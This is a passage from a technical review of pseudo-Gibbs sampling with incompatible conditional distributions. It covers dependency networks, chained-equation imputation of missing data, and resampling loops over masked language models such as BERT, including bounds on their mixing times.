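| Ising model | 1,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Ising model | 100,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Bayesian network | 1,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹ |
| Bayesian network | 100,000 | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |

They also prove that π converges to the true distribution at every state as the number of samples grows. They assume that the true distribution is positive everywhere and that the frequencies in the data converge to the true probabilities. They also assume that the learning program can choose a table with a separate entry for every setting of the other variables, and that the program's complexity penalty is never negative and shrinks to zero for that table.

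The condition on the table limits what the theorem means in practice. With 64 yes-or-no variables, the full table for one variable has about 9 billion billion rows. The penalty that Takabatake and Akaho use becomes negligible only when there are far more samples than rows. The theorem therefore confirms that the informal argument is right in the limit, but no real dataset with that many variables comes near that limit.

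### Small errors between modes

The bound controls the full conditional divergence, which can be tiny even when two joint distributions are very different. Consider two yes-or-no variables that nearly always agree. In the true distribution, "both yes" and "both no" are equally likely, and the variables disagree 0.2% of the time. Now move most of the probability of "both yes" to "both no":

| | True distribution | Shifted distribution |
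|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 49.9% | 10.0% |
| (0,0) | 49.9% | 89.8% |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.1% each | 0.1% each |
| P(A=1 given B=1) | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| P(A=1 given B=0) | 0.002 | 0.001 |

By symmetry, the conditionals for B are the same as those for A. No conditional has changed by as much as 0.01, yet a loop that uses the shifted conditionals will spend 10% of its time at (1,1) instead of 50%. The full conditional divergence from the true distribution to the shifted one is about 0.0025, smaller than the first value in the previous table. The KL divergence is about 0.51, roughly 200 times larger. Takabatake and Akaho's bound holds with equality here, so a tighter version would not help. Their simulated networks may not have had an error like this, but a small full conditional divergence cannot rule one out.

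This happens because the loop rarely crosses between the two modes, the regions where most of the probability lies. To get from (1,1) to (0,0), it must pass through a state where the variables disagree. Under the true conditionals, a crossing takes about 1,000 steps on average in either direction. Under the shifted conditionals, crossing from (1,1) to (0,0) takes about 200 steps and returning takes about 1,800. The share of time the loop spends in each mode depends on the ratio of these crossing times. An error of 0.008 barely changes a probability of 0.998, but it makes the complementary probability of 0.002 five times as large.

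Both distributions in this example have compatible conditionals, so incompatibility is not the cause. The problem can also occur with incompatible conditionals, such as when A's predictor has the shifted conditionals and B's predictor is exactly right. A is then "yes" about 21% of the time instead of 50%.

Heckerman and colleagues came close to this explanation in their own theoretical analysis. They cite a bound that Cho and Meyer proved in 1999. When the transition probabilities of a Markov chain change slightly, the relative change in the long-run probability of a state is at most

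½ × (size of the change) × (longest average time to reach that state from another).

In the two-mode example, the bound allows the probability of (1,1) to change by a factor of almost eight, and it falls by 80%. On the data about careers in mathematics, the bound came to 16.8, which Heckerman and colleagues call "far from tight". But its form supports their conclusion that a dependency network is more likely to tolerate errors in its predictors when its loop mixes quickly. Mixing seems to have been fast in their experiments, so the experiments could not show what happens when it is slow.

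The same effect appears in models with many variables. Jayakumar, Lokhov and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete distributions are learnable from metastable samples*, study samplers that mix well inside one region of the state space but never leave it. They prove that the full conditionals of the resulting samples differ from the true ones, on average over those samples, by at most a constant times the chance of leaving the region in one step. When a sampler that changes one variable at a time needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables to mix, some region has an exponentially small chance of escape. The conditionals can then be almost exactly right even though the samples miss whole modes.

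Jayakumar and colleagues prove that pseudo-likelihood can recover the true Ising model from samples of a single mode. The same few interaction strengths govern every mode of an Ising model, so learning them in one mode also determines the others. A collection of freely fitted predictors lacks this structure, so its behaviour in one mode need not determine its behaviour in another.

### More data and larger models

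Masked language models, such as BERT, learn to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones. Dependency networks learn in a similar way, but a masked language model uses one neural network for all the predictions. *DELA* (2026) shows that training with one token hidden at a time amounts to maximising pseudo-likelihood. This training recovers the joint distribution if the model can represent the true conditionals and its own conditionals are compatible with a unique positive joint distribution.

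Hiding more tokens during training makes better use of the data. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2024) treats masked training as a generalised pseudo-likelihood in which the model jointly predicts k hidden variables from the rest. It proves that, with many samples, the error of the estimated parameters never increases as k grows. When k equals the sequence length, the method becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. *LimiX* (2025) extends the result to tabular data, the original setting of dependency networks, assuming that the model can approximate every conditional.

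Li and colleagues also show that the variance of the estimates is at most C times that of maximum likelihood, where C is large if a loop that redraws the same blocks of variables mixes slowly. Slow mixing therefore weakens the guarantee that errors in the conditionals are small, and it also makes the loop more sensitive to those errors.

They also bound the error of the whole joint distribution for a finite number of samples. For 64 yes-or-no variables, one term of the bound stays above 1 until there are more than 10⁵⁸ samples, so the bound is uninformative at realistic sample sizes. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) shows that, for data that meet a mixing condition, the number of training sequences needed for a given prediction error per token does not depend on sequence length. Some such condition is necessary if the goal is an accurate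 joint distribution, because the two-mode example has a small error per variable and a large error overall.

Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, analyse the two-mode problem for masked training in general. Suppose the training data mix computer code and prose. Once the visible part of a document is enough to identify it as one or the other, the overall share of code in the data hardly affects the model's predictions. Training therefore barely penalises a model that has this share wrong, a failure Cai and Shi call "mode blindness". They prove that if the visible context nearly always identifies the mode, the penalty shrinks exponentially with the number of visible variables, while the error in the joint distribution stays the same.

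In one of their calculations, a model has 1,023 variables and two equally likely modes, but the learner believes the split is 75 to 25. With 511 variables visible in every example, it would take about 10¹¹⁵ examples to detect the mistake in the training loss above the sampling noise. If every variable were hidden in one example in a thousand, about 16,000 examples would be enough. In a smaller model with 63 variables, gradient descent would take about a billion steps to halve an error in the mode weights with 31 variables visible. It took 776 steps when only one variable was visible in a tenth of the examples.

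Natural text is probably less extreme. Cai and Shi estimated how uncertain a classifier remains about whether a passage is code or prose. The uncertainty fell by a factor of about 180 as the context grew from 1 token to 1,024, and over the middle of that range the decline was closer to a power law in context length than to an exponential. The classifiers were fairly simple, so the training signal may fade at a different rate for a large model.

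A loop that redraws one token at a time conditions on all the other tokens, which is where the training signal about the modes is weakest. Heavier masking fixes this in Cai and Shi's analysis because they assume that all the model's conditionals come from one joint distribution, so if training on nearly empty contexts corrects the mode weights, the predictions in nearly full contexts change to match. Nothing forces a real neural network to keep these predictions consistent. It might learn the right share of code from heavily masked examples and still have the wrong probabilities of crossing between modes when only one token is hidden. Li and colleagues also assume a joint distribution in their theorems, and they warn that Gibbs sampling may amplify errors when the conditionals don't come from one.

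Low average error also does not guarantee low error in the states a loop visits. More data and larger models reduce prediction error on contexts like those in the training data, but a loop mostly visits states that are likely under its own conditionals, and some of these may be rare or absent in the data. The conditionals can be inaccurate in those states even when the full conditional divergence is small, because the divergence averages over p and gives little weight to states that are improbable under p.

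The large-sample argument has a more basic problem for a prompted language model. Heckerman and colleagues assumed that all the predictors estimate conditionals of one distribution over the variables, but the prompt presents the questions in a different order at each redraw. If people's answers in the training text depend on question order, even a model that reproduced that text perfectly would have incompatible conditionals, and more data of the same kind would not make them compatible.

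## Filling in missing data one column at a time

Dependency networks learn their predictors from a complete table and then run the loop. Real tables often have gaps, and statisticians fill them with a loop that refits its predictors on every cycle. They call it multiple imputation by chained equations, fully conditional specification or sequential regression, and packages for R, SAS and Stata implement it:

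1. Fill each gap with a random draw from the observed values in its column.
2. Take the first column with gaps and fit a regression that predicts it from all the other columns, using the rows where that column has an observed value.
3. Draw the regression's coefficients at random from the range that the data support, then replace each missing entry in the column with a random draw from the regression's prediction.
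4. Do the same for the next column, using the new values, and so on through the table.
5. Repeat the whole cycle, typically 5 to 20 times, and keep the completed table.

The program repeats this process to produce several completed tables. The analyst computes the quantity of interest in each table and averages the results. With m tables, the statistician Donald Rubin's formula gives the variance of that average as the mean variance within the tables plus (1 + 1/m) times the variance between them. The second term measures the uncertainty that the missing values add.

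The loop's state consists of all the missing entries in the table. Each column can have its own kind of regression, which makes it easy to handle mixed data and to rule out impossible combinations such as pregnant fathers. But the regressions may not all be consistent with a single joint distribution.

### Regressions with no joint model

Liu, Gelman and colleagues (2010), in *On the Stationary Distribution of Iterative Imputations*, give a small example. One regression predicts *x* from *y* with a quadratic curve, and the other predicts *y* from *x* with a straight line:

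x given y ~ Normal(β₁y + β₂y², 1) and y given x ~ Normal(λx, 1).

As with the two yes-or-no answers, the ratio of the two conditionals must be a function of *x* times a function of *y*. In the logarithm of the ratio, the only terms that involve both variables are

x(β₁y + β₂y²) − λxy.

They cancel for all *x* and *y* only if β₂ = 0 and β₁ = λ, so any real curvature makes the regressions incompatible.

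Regressions of different kinds can be compatible. Suppose a linear regression predicts a continuous variable from a yes-or-no variable, and a logistic regression predicts the yes-or-no variable from the continuous one. Both can come from a joint model in which the continuous variable is normally distributed with a different mean for "yes" and "no". The logistic slope must then equal the linear slope divided by the residual variance.

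Liu and colleagues use "compatible" to describe families of regressions, with coefficients still to be estimated from the data. Two straight-line regressions are compatible in this sense because a bivariate normal distribution can produce both. A pair of fitted lines may still be incompatible, since each regression uses a different set of rows.

### What large samples guarantee

For compatible families, Liu and colleagues compare the imputation loop with a Gibbs sampler for the joint model. Given the same coefficients, both draw a missing entry from the same distribution. They differ only in how they learn the coefficients, because a joint model can also use the distribution of the predictors. Under certain conditions, this difference acts like a change of prior, whose effect shrinks as rows are added. The loop's stationary distribution then approaches the joint model's posterior distribution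 for the missing entries. The theorem assumes that the loop and the sampler each have a unique stationary distribution and that neither mixes too slowly.

For incompatible families, Liu and colleagues instead prove that the combined estimates converge to the true values as the table grows, provided every regression is flexible enough to include the true conditional. For example, if the true relationship is a straight line, a regression with an unnecessary quadratic term qualifies. As the table grows, the estimated quadratic coefficient tends to zero and the regressions approach a compatible set. The proof again assumes a unique stationary distribution, and it also requires that, for each column, the number of rows missing only that entry grows without limit.

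One simulation used 1,000 datasets of 10,000 rows, each with two yes-or-no variables and five continuous ones, and with 30% of the data removed at random. The logistic regressions for the yes-or-no variables included interactions that the linear regressions lacked, so the set of conditional models was incompatible. Averaged over 50 imputations per dataset, the estimated regression coefficients were centred on their true values.

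The theorem does not guarantee that a confidence interval has the right width, even when the estimate converges to the right value. Rubin's variance formula relies on imputations from a joint model's posterior distribution, and Liu and colleagues say the formula is not guaranteed to remain correct when the regressions are incompatible.

Zhu and Raghunathan, in *Convergence Properties of a Sequential Regression Multiple Imputation Algorithm*, prove convergence, but only for tables in which each row has at most one missing value. They simplify the loop by using the best-fitting coefficients instead of random draws. If every regression model includes the true conditional distribution, the fitted regressions converge to the true ones. For some families, including linear regressions, they converge to the best-fitting joint model even when that model is wrong.

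Regressions for counts behave differently. Zhu and Raghunathan simulated 30,000 rows in which Y was Poisson and X, given Y, was Poisson with a log mean of 3 − 0.3Y. A third of the rows were complete, a third lacked X and a third lacked Y. The loop filled in each variable using a Poisson regression on the other. The two regressions can come from one joint model only if their slopes are equal, but the loop settled on −0.1 for Y given X and −0.2 for X given Y.

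The second slope should have been −0.3. The regression for X had the correct form, but half of its rows contained Y values imputed by the other regression, which had the wrong form. Because the gaps were completely random, dropping the incomplete rows would have given about −0.3. When the data came from a joint model that fitted both regressions, the loop recovered −0.3 in both directions.

### The order of the columns

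If we freeze the fitted regressions, the imputation loop for a single row becomes an ordinary pseudo-Gibbs sampler. For discrete variables with positive conditionals, this sampler converges under every fixed update order. Kuo and Wang prove this by showing that each full cycle reduces the KL divergence from the limit to the current distribution until the two are equal.

As with the yes-or-no questions, orders in the same cycle give each individual column the same distribution. With four or more columns, some of these orders also share joint distributions of some columns. For example, the limits for 1-2-3-4 and 3-4-1-2 have the same joint distribution of columns 1 and 2, and of columns 3 and 4, although the dependence between columns 1 and 3 may differ.

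Kuo and Wang suggest imputing once from each stopping point of a cycle. The distribution of each column then stays the same across the completed tables, and each regression holds exactly in one of them. In their 2024 paper, they compute the limit for each stopping point by replacing one conditional at a time and keeping the intermediate results, which works when the table of joint probabilities is small enough to store.

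How much the order matters in practice is less clear. Kuo and Wang cite Hughes and colleagues, who found order effects everywhere but suggested they may be negligible, and Chen and colleagues, who found that different orders gave very different joint distributions. Li, Yu and Rubin warned in 2012, with an example, that the order can change the result. Zhu and Raghunathan reply that the example keeps the conditionals fixed, whereas an imputation program re-estimates them from the data on every cycle. This is a fair defence of imputation, but it does not apply to a language model whose weights stay fixed while the loop runs.

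### A compromise between conditionals

A random scan avoids choosing an order, and Muré's "optimal compromise" gives its limit an interpretation. For a joint distribution π, the misfit is

Σᵢ Σₓ [π(rest of x without i) · qᵢ(value of i | rest) − π(x)]².

Each term measures how much the probability of one state would change if the program redrew one variable. The misfit is zero when π has all the required conditionals. The random-scan limit has the smallest misfit only among distributions that satisfy a balance condition on their marginals.

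Muré defends that condition using an example with three yes-or-no variables. A and B are each a fair coin flip, whatever the other variables are. C is always "yes" when A and B agree and is a coin flip when they differ. If C is "no", A and B must differ, but their conditionals still make each one a fair coin flip regardless of the other.

In the optimal compromise, A and B remain independent, and C is "yes" with probability 5/6 when A and B agree and 2/3 when they differ. This gives a misfit of about 0.021. A looser condition that constrains only the one-variable marginals lowers the misfit to about 0.019, partly by putting less probability on the states where the conditionals conflict. As a result, A and B agree only 46% of the time.

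The compromise also stays the same if the analyst re-expresses a variable, for example by replacing income with its logarithm, and converts the conditionals to match. This is useful for imputation, where the choice of scale is often arbitrary. But the theorem assumes fixed conditionals and a random scan, whereas standard imputation programs refit their regressions and go through the columns in order. It also concerns only agreement with the regressions, which doesn't help if the regressions are wrong.

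### Does incompatibility harm the estimates?

Critics object that imputations from incompatible regressions are not draws from any stated model, so it is unclear what uncertainty they represent. Practitioners answer that the estimates are usually good anyway. Their best-known evidence is *Fully conditional specification in multivariate imputation* (Van Buuren, Brand and colleagues, 2006). Rubin co-wrote both this paper and the 2012 warning.

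Van Buuren and colleagues drew 1,000 rows of two variables, Y₁ and Y₂, from a bivariate normal distribution with means of 5, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. They removed values in three patterns, targeting high values, middle values or the tails. In the first pattern, about half the entries were missing, and a quarter of the rows were missing both values. The program always imputed Y₁ with a linear regression on Y₂. It imputed Y₂ from Y₁ in the compatible version, and from Y₁² or log Y₁ in the two incompatible ones. It ran five cycles and made five imputations in each of 500 repetitions.

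The table gives the average estimated slope of Y₁ on Y₂, which should be 0.600. The percentages show how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| Method | High values missing | Middle missing | Tails missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rows only | 0.597 (93%) | 0.678 (79%) | 0.556 (78%) |
| Compatible, Y₁ | 0.595 (95%) | 0.613 (94%) | 0.596 (94%) |
| Incompatible, Y₁² | 0.589 (95%) | 0.601 (94%) | 0.590 (94%) |
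| Incompatible, log Y₁ | 0.582 (95%) | 0.579 (94%) | 0.590 (95%) |

The incompatible versions did about as well as the compatible one and, in two of the three patterns, much better than dropping incomplete rows. Van Buuren and colleagues conclude that incompatibility may be a relatively minor problem.

The test was milder than it looks, though. Nearly all values of Y₁ lie between 2 and 8, where its square and logarithm are almost linear. Both have a correlation of about 0.99 with Y₁, so the wrong regressions made nearly the same predictions as the right one.

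The sample size also made the error harder to detect. The lowest estimate, 0.579, is too far from 0.600 to be simulation noise, but the standard error was 0.058, so the confidence intervals were wide compared with the error. With 100,000 rows, the standard error would be about a tenth as large, but a bias caused by the wrong regression would remain, so the intervals would usually miss the true value.

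Zhu and Raghunathan's main simulation separates compatibility from fit. They generated pairs of skewed positive variables, removed about 25% of the values of each, and compared four pairs of regressions. They scored each pair of regressions by the largest difference between the joint cumulative distribution before deletion and after imputation, averaged over 500 datasets, so lower scores are better.

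| Pair of regressions | Compatible family? | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on cube roots | Yes | 0.0288 |
| The same, with an extra term in one direction | No | 0.0257 |
| Two gamma regressions | No | 0.0188 |
| Both regressions of the correct form | Not necessarily | 0.0155 |

Two incompatible pairs of regressions scored better than the compatible pair because they fitted the data better. Zhu and Raghunathan conclude that the fit of each regression matters more than compatibility. This result is stronger evidence than a single slope estimate would be, because the score covers the whole joint distribution of the two variables.

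Van Buuren and colleagues also imputed wind speeds from Irish weather stations, using linear regressions, which belong to a compatible family. On simulated normal data with the same means and correlations, the 95% interval for the correlation between Roche's Point and Dublin contained the true value 95% of the time. On the real measurements, it did so only 79% of the time. The real wind speeds do not follow a normal distribution, which can explain the drop in a way that incompatibility cannot.

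The practitioners are therefore right that incompatibility alone often does little damage to an estimate. The critics' point about uncertainty is harder to dismiss, because the only evidence that the intervals are reliable comes from a few small simulations, and no general theorem supports it. None of these simulations had more than seven variables with missing values, so they also provide little evidence about how order effects build up across a large table.

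### Observed entries as an anchor

Imputation has an advantage that many other resampling loops lack, because the program never changes the observed entries. Zhu and Raghunathan give an example in which this makes the difference between settling and never settling. Two positive variables have exponential conditionals, with

mean of y given x = 1/(θ₁x) and mean of x given y = 1/(θ₂y).

No joint distribution has these conditionals. Even when θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, the only candidate is proportional to exp(−θxy), which integrates to infinity. If a loop repeatedly redraws both variables with θ fixed, each cycle multiplies *x* by the ratio of two independent exponential draws. The logarithm of *x* therefore follows a random walk, so the loop has no stationary distribution.

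Now suppose the variables are columns in a large table and each row is missing at most one value. In a row with an observed *x*, the program only redraws *y*, so *x* cannot drift. The complete rows also keep the coefficients from drifting. The program estimates 1/θ₁ as the average of x · y over the rows with an observed *y*. This average is a fixed number E in the complete rows and about 1/θ₂ in the rows with an imputed *x*, so the new estimate is a weighted average of E and 1/θ₂. The next estimate of 1/θ₂ is likewise a weighted average of E and 1/θ₁, so both estimates converge to E.

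On each cycle, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of

[π₁/(π₀ + π₁)] · [π₂/(π₀ + π₂)],

where π₀ is the share of complete rows, π₁ the share missing *x* and π₂ the share missing *y*. Each bracket is the proportion of imputed predictors in one regression. Zhu and Raghunathan derive the same factor for two linear regressions when the gaps are completely random. If the three groups are the same size, the factor is 1/4, and after five cycles only about a thousandth of the initial error is left. If only 1% of the rows are complete and the rest are evenly split, a hundredfold reduction takes about 115 cycles. With no complete rows the factor is 1, and the two regressions just copy each other's estimates.

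This helps to explain why five cycles were enough for Van Buuren and colleagues. They also report that applications with many missing values and high correlations needed several hundred. A row with both values missing has no observed value to constrain its imputations, so in the exponential example its imputed values would wander even after the coefficients had settled.

The observed entries also limit how much bad imputations can distort the results. If 10% of the rows have gaps, no proportion computed from the completed table can differ by more than 10 percentage points from its value in the full data. Once the regressions have settled, the order of the columns matters only in rows with at least two gaps, since a row with one gap is filled with a draw conditioned on its observed values.

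Most analysts need only a few averages or regression slopes from the completed tables, so an error elsewhere in the joint distribution may never affect their results. An agency that publishes a completed survey is less protected from such errors because it cannot know which relationships other people will study.

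## Resampling the tokens of a masked language model

An imputation program leaves the observed entries unchanged and refits its regressions on every cycle. By contrast, a loop that rewrites text with a masked language model usually allows every token (a word or part of a word) to be redrawn and keeps the model's weights fixed.

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, ran a random-scan loop of this kind with BERT, starting from a row of 40 mask symbols. At each step, they masked one position and drew a new token for it from BERT's predicted distribution given the rest of the row.

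Filling all 40 positions takes about 170 steps on average, because a random scan often revisits filled positions. BERT predicts each token from an incomplete text until every position is filled, after which the loop redraws each token from its full conditional.

The resulting text was readable but uneven. On a four-point fluency scale, human raters gave the smaller version of BERT an average of 2.65 and the larger one 2.37. GPT, a left-to-right model about the size of the smaller BERT, scored 2.80. BERT's sentences were much more varied than GPT's. On a measure of shared phrases, where lower means more varied, BERT and real Wikipedia text both scored about 10, while GPT scored 40.

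### BERT as a Markov random field

Wang and Cho described BERT as a Markov random field, a model that gives each text x a weight w(x) and a probability of w(x)/Z. They defined the weight as a product with one factor for each of the T positions:

w(x) = φ₁(x) · φ₂(x) · … · φ_T(x),

where log φₜ(x) is BERT's score for the token xₜ when position t is masked. The conditionals of a Markov random field are compatible, so a Gibbs sampler that used them would converge to w(x)/Z.

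However, their loop used different conditionals. They took the full conditional of xₜ to be BERT's ordinary prediction at position t, which depends only on the scores there. But BERT also reads xₜ when it predicts every other token, so changing xₜ changes the other factors too, and the field's real conditional depends on all of them. The other factors would cancel, making the loop's conditional correct, if changing xₜ affected only φₜ. Cho later published this correction in *BERT has a Mouth and must Speak* and took the blame for the mistake. BERT's predictions are still conditional distributions, but they may not all come from a single joint distribution.

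The two yes-or-no answers about Polaris and the North Star show the size of the error. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) points out that the factors can be BERT's probabilities instead of its raw scores, which makes w(x) the pseudo-likelihood. The four states then have these weights:

- (1,1): 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- (1,0): 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
- (0,1): 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- (0,0): 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

In this field, the probability of a "yes" about the North Star given a "yes" about Polaris is 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, but the loop draws it with probability 0.6. Compatible conditionals would not remove the error. If each answer matches the other with probability 0.9, a joint distribution with those conditionals exists, but the field built from their product makes the answers match with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Sampling from the field requires an extra step that accepts or rejects each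 redraw.

Wang and Cho's loop is therefore a pseudo-Gibbs sampler with a random scan. If it draws from BERT's full predicted distribution, it has exactly one limit, which isn't the distribution defined by the Markov random field. In their experiments they drew only from the 100 most probable tokens, so a single limit is no longer guaranteed.

### How much the conditionals conflict

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, extend the parameter count for yes-or-no variables to text. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a length of L, a joint distribution has |V|^L − 1 free parameters. A masked model has L positions to predict, |V|^(L−1) possible contexts for each and |V| − 1 free probabilities in each context, which makes

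L · (|V|^L − |V|^(L−1)).

For a large vocabulary, this is about L times as many as the joint distribution has. A left-to-right model has |V| − 1 free probabilities for the first token, |V| · (|V| − 1) for the second, and so on. These add up to |V|^L − 1, the same number as the joint distribution has, so the model's next-token predictions always define one joint distribution.

The count shows only that the conditionals could conflict, as Young and colleagues acknowledge. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, far fewer than the number of possible contexts, so its conditionals cannot all vary independently. How much they conflict has to be measured.

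Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, measured incompatibility with a "rectangle test". They took a text with token A at one position and B at another, and chose replacements A′ and B′. The four possible texts form the corners of a rectangle. As in the test for two yes-or-no answers, two routes lead from (A, B) to (A′, B′), one changing A first and the other changing B first. Along each route, they added up the log odds of the new token against the old one at each step. The difference between the two totals is δ, and any nonzero δ proves incompatibility. In the Polaris example, δ has a magnitude of 2.60.

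For each model, they tested 300 rectangles drawn from a collection of web passages, choosing replacements from the model's top 50 predictions. RoBERTa and ModernBERT are later models of the same kind as BERT.

| Model | Parameters | Average size of δ | As an odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 0.644 | 1.9 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 0.798 | 2.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.705 | 2.0 |
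| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.735 | 2.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | 150 million | 0.753 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0 | 1 |

The two answers for a typical rectangle thus differ by a factor of about two in the odds, compared with 13.5 for Polaris. This is a moderate conflict. If two yes-or-no answers are each "yes" half the time and their odds ratios differ by a factor of two, the choice of stopping point can change how often they agree by at most 9 percentage points. But δ varies widely in size and tends to be larger for pairs of tokens that strongly influence each other. A 20-token text also has 190 pairs of positions, and the averages don't show whether the conflicts add up or cancel.

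GPT-2, a left-to-right model, scores zero by construction. Sana and colleagues calculated each log odds as the difference between the log probabilities that GPT-2 gives to two whole texts, so both routes add up to the log probability of the last text minus that of the first. Even an untrained model would score zero. The result does not carry over to left-to-right models prompted to fill in blanks, which *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) found to be less consistent than masked models.

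Young and colleagues had already measured the same quantity in another form. They used sets of four two-word phrases in one context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs" in a sentence about popular pets. Eight conditional probabilities link the four phrases, and if the model is consistent, any seven determine the eighth. Over 7,431 sets, the log of the eighth probability calculated this way differed from the log of the model's own value by an average of 0.836 for RoBERTa-base and 0.792 for RoBERTa-large. Some of the calculated probabilities were above 1. This difference in logs equals the absolute value of δ, so two groups using different texts and different ways of choosing replacements both found a discrepancy of about a factor of two.

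Neither set of results shows a clear improvement with model size. RoBERTa-large scored slightly worse than RoBERTa-base on the rectangles and slightly better on the phrases. The two models are similar in size by current standards. In the rectangle test, each model also supplied its own replacement tokens, so the models were not tested on the same rectangles.

Wagner and colleagues did find larger masked models more consistent, on a different test. They masked two neighbouring tokens and calculated the probability of the original pair twice, filling in the left token first and then the right token first. Both calculations use predictions made with two tokens masked as well as with one, whereas the rectangle test uses only predictions made with one token masked. Combining the order differences at the four corners of a rectangle so that the two-mask predictions cancel gives δ. A larger model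 could therefore do better on their test by improving its two-mask predictions, without any change in δ. A loop that masks one token at a time never uses those predictions, so δ is the relevant measure for it.

Inconsistency can also change a model's preferred answer. Young and colleagues tested the model UL2-20B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. The model predicted each answer under ten masking patterns, some of which also hid part of the question and then supplied the hidden words separately. On average, two patterns led to different answers 14% of the time. This figure compares separate predictions of the same answer, so it doesn't measure δ or the effect of a loop. Taking the most confident prediction across patterns often raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that the conflicting predictions contain some useful information.

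Sana and colleagues attribute incompatibility to the training objective. Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, proves that the objective alone cannot explain it, because a masked model that matched the true conditional in every context would have compatible conditionals, as in the large-sample argument for dependency networks. Kim points instead to limited model capacity, imperfect optimisation and contexts that training rarely covers. Coverage may matter a lot in the rectangle test, because three of the four texts contain replaced tokens and may be unlike anything in the training data. Kim does not measure how much each cause contributes.

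### When the loop mixes quickly

The random-scan loop has a single limit despite these conflicts, but it may take a very long time to reach it. Sana and colleagues give one condition for fast mixing and another for slow mixing. Both depend on the temperature τ, which divides the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities.

The condition for fast mixing limits how much the tokens influence one another. Let cᵢⱼ(τ) be the largest change in the prediction at position i that anyone can cause by changing only the token at position j. They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. The total influence on the most sensitive position is

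α(τ) = the maximum over i of Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(τ).

If α(τ) is less than 1, the loop is within a total variation distance of ε from its limit after at most

n/(1 − α(τ)) · (log n + log 1/ε)

steps, where n is the number of tokens. For fixed α and ε this grows as n log n. A random scan needs about n log n steps just to pick every position once, so little improvement on this rate is possible.

The proof compares two copies of the loop that start from different texts. At every step both copies redraw the same position, with their draws paired so that the new tokens match as often as possible. The chance that the tokens differ is then the total variation distance between the two predictions.

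Let D be the largest chance, over all positions, that the copies currently differ there. One can turn one copy's text into the other's by changing one token at a time. Each change at a position j alters the prediction at position i by at most cᵢⱼ, so after a redraw of position i the copies differ there with probability at most αD. The scan picks each position with probability 1/n, so every step multiplies D by at most

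1 − (1 − α)/n.

After t steps, D is at most e^(−(1−α)t/n), so the chance that the copies differ anywhere is at most n·e^(−(1−α)t/n). Setting this last expression equal to ε and solving for t gives the bound. If one copy started from the limiting distribution, the other copy's distribution must now be close to it.

Sana and colleagues' proof tracks the expected number of differing positions. It sums the influence that one position has on all the others, whereas their α sums the influence that one position receives. The argument above uses α as they define it and gives the same bound on the mixing time.

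Raising the temperature always helps meet the condition, because cᵢⱼ is at most a constant divided by τ. But BERT needs a very high temperature. On a 14-token sentence, Sana and colleagues estimated α at 1.04 for τ = 10 and 0.94 for τ = 11. They could not try every context, so the true values may be higher, and the condition may still fail at 11. Text sampled at τ = 10 includes the words "guarantees easiest reeling coin Lung".

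Mixing seems to become fast at much lower temperatures. Sana and colleagues ran two copies of a RoBERTa-base loop from unrelated web passages, paired their draws as in the proof, and recorded when the texts became identical. This happened quickly above a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2. Well below that range, it did not happen within 10,000 steps. The boundary was higher for longer texts.

The theoretical condition is much stricter because it has to hold even in the worst possible context. Sana and colleagues suggest that the loop soon leaves coherent text and spends most of its time in incoherent text, where tokens influence one another less. If so, mixing is fast partly because the text has become incoherent. The experiment also starts only from ordinary passages, so it could miss a region that is hard to leave but rarely reached from them. If the copies fail to meet, that doesn't prove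 mixing is slow, since a better way of pairing the draws might bring them together sooner.

### When the loop gets stuck

The slow-mixing bound concerns a basin, a set B of texts that the loop rarely leaves. Suppose that any step out of B has to replace the model's top-scoring token with one that scores at least Δ lower. Each such replacement has a probability of at most e^(−Δ/τ). There are fewer than |V| replacements at any position, so the chance of leaving B in one step is at most |V| · e^(−Δ/τ). If B also has at most half of the stationary probability, the mixing time is at least

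e^(Δ/τ) / (4|V|).

The lower bound grows exponentially as the temperature falls. It grows exponentially with the length of the text only if Δ grows in proportion to the length.

To look for basins, Sana and colleagues ran 30 loops with BERT for 10,000 steps each at τ = 1. They counted a loop as trapped while its text changed very little in meaning over 300 steps, as measured by a separate model that turns text into vectors. They found 17 traps, which lasted 150 to 4,950 steps and averaged 671.

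In four of the traps, every token was BERT's top choice, as the theorem requires. The longest trap was a row of 15 full stops, each with a probability of at least 0.997. At those probabilities, the loop would change a full stop at most about 15 times in 4,950 steps, and with the others in place it would nearly always change it back. A more meaningful trap, a sentence about the theme song for *Jesus Christ Superstar*, lasted 650 steps.

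The other 13 traps each contained at least one token that was not the top choice, so the theorem does not cover them. Some were groups of similar texts. One loop spent more than 3,000 steps moving among versions of a sentence about population density that differed only in details such as the number.

The theorem explains why traps exist but not how long they last. For the row of full stops, Δ was 7.46. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the lower bound on the mixing time at τ = 1 is 0.014 steps, which is uninformative because every mixing time is longer than that. For the same text and margin, the bound would be about 25 steps at τ = 0.5 and 10²⁷ steps at τ = 0.1, provided the row of full stops still had at most half of the stationary probability.

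The traps also took up only about 11,400 of the 300,000 steps, or 4%, and the full stops accounted for over two-fifths of that. But the detection rule may have missed some traps, and a trap that few loops reach in 10,000 steps could still have a large share of the stationary distribution.

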